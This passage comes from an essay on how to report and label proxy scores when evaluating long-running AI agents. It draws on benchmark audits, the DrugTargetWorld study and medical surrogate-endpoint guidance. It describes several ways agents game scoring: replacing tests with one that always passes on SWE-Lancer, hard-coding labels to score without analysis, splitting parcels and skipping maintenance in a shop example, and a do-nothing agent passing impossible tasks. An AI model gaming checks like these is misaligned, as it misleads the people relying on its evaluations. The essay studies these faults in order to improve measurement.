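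- Reasonable proxies rank the agents differently. In RetailBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sold more units than GPT-5.5 but finished with less than half its net worth.
- No paired data link the score to the outcome. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, discuss a trial in which language models identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy from complete written cases, but accuracy fell to 34% when people consulted the models in conversation.

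An empty agent, which never responds, passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o. It did so because some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes any run that leaves the booking database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing gets the same result as one that understands the rule. An evaluator who can't fix such a fault can at least publish the do-nothing score, so that readers can see that an agent that passes 60% of the tasks is only 22 points ahead of one that never responds.

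Doubtful runs matter only if they could change the claim. Suppose an agent clearly completes 60 tasks out of 100, clearly fails 25 and leaves 15 in doubt. Its success rate is between 60% and 75%. The claim that it completes more than half is true however the doubtful runs are scored, but whether it beats a rival that completes 70% depends on how they are scored.

Rankings need a similar limit, because anyone can find an unreasonable measure that reverses them. A fair test is whether the people commissioning the work would have accepted the measure before they saw the results.

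The medical trial shows why paired data are hard to replace. Raman and colleagues divide the fall in accuracy from 95% to 34% into steps. Replacing doctors' descriptions with patients' own words lowered accuracy to 83%, and moving from single questions to conversations lowered it to 64%. A better benchmark could include both changes. They attribute the other 30 points to what people did with the models' advice, which nobody can learn from the conversations alone. They got that figure by subtraction, so it also includes any difference that the first two steps missed.

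### How this compares with published guidance

Guidance on AI benchmarks usually discusses these as problems of construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity in *Measuring what Matters* as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what people want to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles gave evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so most predate agents that work for days.

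Several of the eight recommendations in that review overlap with the conditions above. For example, Bean and colleagues warn that when a whole field keeps trying to improve on one benchmark, it gradually selects methods that suit that benchmark, even if every developer acts in good faith. An agent can therefore be selected on a measure its developer never trained it on. None of the recommendations deals specifically with consequences that arrive after the test ends.

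*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies three ideas from psychological testing to agents. An evaluation has content validity if it covers everything it should, not only the part that is easy to measure. The shop's score lacks content validity because it leaves out customers' goodwill. A score has criterion validity if it correlates with an outside standard, measured at the same time or later, and checking this requires paired data. Convergent evidence is agreement between related measures, so it is missing when cash and sales rank two agents differently.

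*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that researchers have treated a benchmark's score, an AI judge's verdict and checks of the agent's action log as interchangeable measures of "success". The paper separates whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy and whether it was right to commit to an action. A shop agent that refunds a customer without asking for the required receipt has handled the task but broken the policy, so two evaluators could disagree about that run without either making a mistake.

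Zhu and colleagues offer a checklist for agent benchmarks. It covers whether a passing grade means the agent did the task, and whether doing the task requires the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found faults in the grading of seven, faults in the tasks of seven, and incomplete reporting in all ten. On SWE-Lancer, one of the ten, an agent could score 100% by replacing the tests with one that always passes.

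The checklist covers only the agent's ability. An agent may have every skill needed to run a shop and still leave the business unsound, for example by putting off repairs. A label therefore also has to address whether that ability leads to a good outcome.

Official guidance is still incomplete. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, does not cover interpreting results or evaluating agents. In January 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a draft that covers agents and has a section on analysing and reporting results (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). NIST researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that people generalise some results "unjustifiably" beyond the test setting. They list as an open question how well tests before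 release predict performance afterwards. A later NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), would have organisations build tests around their own objectives.

The closest precedent for a label comes from medicine. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives an 11-item checklist for trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. Researchers following it should say in the abstract that they used a surrogate and which outcome it replaces. They should also give the evidence for the link between the two, say whether that evidence comes from the same setting, discuss whether the trial could have detected harms, and describe any plans to check the real outcome. A label for an agent also needs to cover how the agent might find new ways to raise its score. The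 checklist has no such item, since a drug can't look for ways to raise a measure.

### When a score can stand as the answer

A score needs no label if it is the objective by definition, as the result of a chess game is when the question is whether an agent won. The same win becomes a proxy once someone uses it as evidence of intelligence. After computers mastered chess, some people stopped treating it as a test of intelligence, and critics accused them of moving the goalposts. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these people were often sensibly updating an imperfect proxy. The question also has to specify which methods are allowed, because Astra's wins with a chess program's help don't show how well it plays alone.

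Researchers can also report a score as the answer, without labelling it a proxy, if they have validated it for the decision at hand and still audit it, as in Schultzberg's support-team example. This applies even when the outcome arrives after the cut-off date, because the records that pair scores with outcomes include those later outcomes.

A score validated for one decision isn't automatically valid for another. Manyara and colleagues cite strong evidence from drug trials that lowering blood pressure prevents heart attacks, strokes and deaths. They say researchers need more evidence before assuming the same for renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by disabling nerves around the kidneys. Similarly, if all the shop owner's records came from small edits to a prompt, the owner would need more evidence before using the score to decide whether to replace one model with another.

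### What a label contains

The owner's first draft of a letter to the bank says, "The agent succeeded." A label replaces that sentence with five pieces of information:

| Part of the label | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| Objective | A sound business in five years |
| Proxy | A score of 91 out of 100, calculated from orders shipped, days open and cash held at six months |
| Evidence for the link | Among shops run by people with £5,000 to £40,000 in cash, those with more cash at six months were more often sound at five years. No shop run by an agent has reached five years. |
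| Known failure | The grader counts parcels as orders, so splitting baskets raises the score. Skipping maintenance also raises it if the repairs fall due after month six. |
| Direction of likely error | Too high. Skipped maintenance alone could leave £3,200 of repairs to pay. |

The letter can be shorter: "The agent kept the shop open for six months, shipped 4,000 parcels and finished with £30,000. Human-run shops with that much cash have usually lasted, but nobody has checked whether this is true of shops run by agents. These figures probably make the business look healthier than it is." The bank may still lend the money, but it might ask to see the maintenance records first.

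The direction of error is easy to leave out of a label, but it can determine which conclusions are safe. If all the likely errors raise the score, a low score is still evidence of poor performance. But errors can also lower scores. OSWorld tests agents on computer tasks, some of which use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered a leading agent's measured performance there by 28 percentage points. A reader who assumed that benchmarks always overstate performance would have adjusted that score in the wrong direction. When errors could either raise or lower the score and nobody knows which are larger, the accurate entry for direction is "unknown".

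The owner can get help writing the label. Raman and colleagues propose that a benchmark's designers write down its assumptions once and that each user records which ones hold in their own setting. Whoever wrote the shop's grader should know that it counts parcels, but only the owner can say that the objective is a sound business in five years rather than, for example, a quick sale.

### A benchmark with a penalty for the wrong label

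*DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can recognise a misleading surrogate. Each of its 20 simulated worlds contains genetic data, protein levels and health records for 54,000 invented people. The agent must find which of 2,941 proteins cause a heart disease and say whether a drug should block or activate each of those. The researchers built the worlds, so they know the right answers.

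Every world also contains a harmful surrogate, a protein that improves the appearance of the heart on scans but increases deaths from heart disease, much like the heart drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats and killed patients. For each protein it proposes, the agent predicts whether a treatment that improves the disease measure through that protein would also improve survival ("aligned"), worsen it ("misaligned") or have an unknown effect. An agent that proposes the harmful surrogate and calls it aligned loses 30 points out of 100, as much as it could earn for identifying all the true causes. If it calls the surrogate misaligned or unknown, it avoids the deduction, but the protein still counts as a wrong answer.

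The better agents often proposed the harmful surrogate but usually labelled it correctly. Claude Opus 5 proposed it in 44 of 60 runs and labelled it harmful in 30 of those. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed it in 25 runs and labelled it harmful in 16. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B labelled it beneficial every time they proposed it.

The penalty has two weaknesses. The total score can't go below zero, so an agent that would otherwise have earned 8 points loses only 8 for recommending a drug that kills people. More than half of the 540 runs scored zero. An agent can also avoid the penalty by marking every protein "unknown", which doesn't lower its score because predictions about proteins earn no points.

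Another part of the scoring handles uncertainty better. Some worlds contain a pair of proteins that the agent can't tell apart from the health data alone. The agent gets no points for choosing the right one without an experiment, up to 17.5 for saying that the pair is unresolved, and 25 for choosing correctly after testing the protein it chose.

Agents almost never detected effects that arrived late. Fifteen worlds had a protein whose effect appeared mainly over five years. The cheaper of the two experiments measured only immediate effects, while the more expensive one covered five years. None of the 413 experiments that agents bought tested one of these proteins, and agents identified one as a cause in only one run in 405. They may have failed to notice these proteins among thousands of others, so the result doesn't show that they chose to ignore late effects.

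DrugTargetWorld's own score would also need to be labelled a proxy. Margolis and colleagues say that agents could exploit the expensive experiment, which, unlike any real experiment, returns exactly zero for every harmless non-causal protein. The score also depends on an agent's final claims, regardless of the reasoning behind them. Two models hard-coded "aligned" labels without a supporting analysis and still scored 75.

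The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.6 points overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better at identifying the true causes. Most of Opus 5's lead comes from how well it measured the disease, and without credit for that, the lead is 0.9 points (confidence interval −3.6 to 5.5). A company that only wants a list of promising proteins has little reason to prefer Opus 5 on this evidence.

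### Is everything a proxy?

A critic could object that every measure is a proxy, so the label is uninformative. Even having a sound business in five years is partly a proxy for the income and security the owner hopes to get from it, and nearly every score for a long-running agent will meet at least one of the seven conditions.

The label "proxy" is uninformative without the evidence linking the score to the outcome it stands for, and that evidence varies enormously from one proxy to another. Manyara and colleagues compare two surrogates from real trials. For blood pressure, researchers could cite 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. For parathyroid hormone, which helps to control calcium in the blood, researchers knew that patients with very high levels died and broke bones more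 often, but they had no published data showing that the reduction they were aiming for helped patients.

Both measures are surrogates, but a patient has much better reason to trust a drug that lowers blood pressure. Readers often can't learn from trial reports how far to trust a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of trials from 2005 and 2006 in which only 37 of the 109 that used a surrogate as the main outcome discussed whether it was valid. They also cite a review of cancer trials that looked at the correlation between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival. The correlation was 0.7 or less for 52% of surrogates and at least 0.85 for only 23%.

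### Do the warnings ignore what proxies are good for?

Labels could also make people distrust useful measures. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture when a simple metric replaces a complex value, and argues that the metric distorts what people care about. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases, but points out that distortion alone doesn't make proxies bad on balance. People often need a proxy to make any decision at all, because the thing they care about is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore uses a mathematical model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020 to examine when maximising a proxy leads to a worse outcome.

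Neth's main example has two good things, which for the shop could be cash (x) and goodwill (y). The shop's true value is x + y. Neither x nor y can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. The best possible shop has about 3.32 of each, for a total value of 6.64. An agent that maximises cash alone ends with about 4.25 of cash and no goodwill.

Whether that is a disaster depends on where the shop started. A struggling shop with 2 of each has a value of 4, so even pursuing only cash leaves it slightly better off, at 4.25. A good shop with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25. Only the good shop meets Neth's general condition for harm, which is that the proxy omits something that currently contributes to value and that any outcome with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present.

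In the model, maximising cash as a proxy for the shop's true value gives a result about 2.4 below the best possible. Measuring and maximising the true value is therefore better for the owner only if it costs less than 2.4.

These advantages are real, and labelling the score a proxy doesn't remove them. The owner of the struggling shop can reasonably tell the agent to raise cash, while the bank can see from the label that goodwill may be falling. Manyara and colleagues take the same approach in their checklist, asking researchers to be open about a surrogate without requiring them to change the trial.

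Neth's result also describes only the outcome of complete maximisation, not how soon the harm begins. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, but warns that the effects may be delayed. The shop's owner could watch repeat custom and unpaid repairs for early signs of trouble, but those are also proxies, and they will need their own labels if the agent learns that the owner is watching them.
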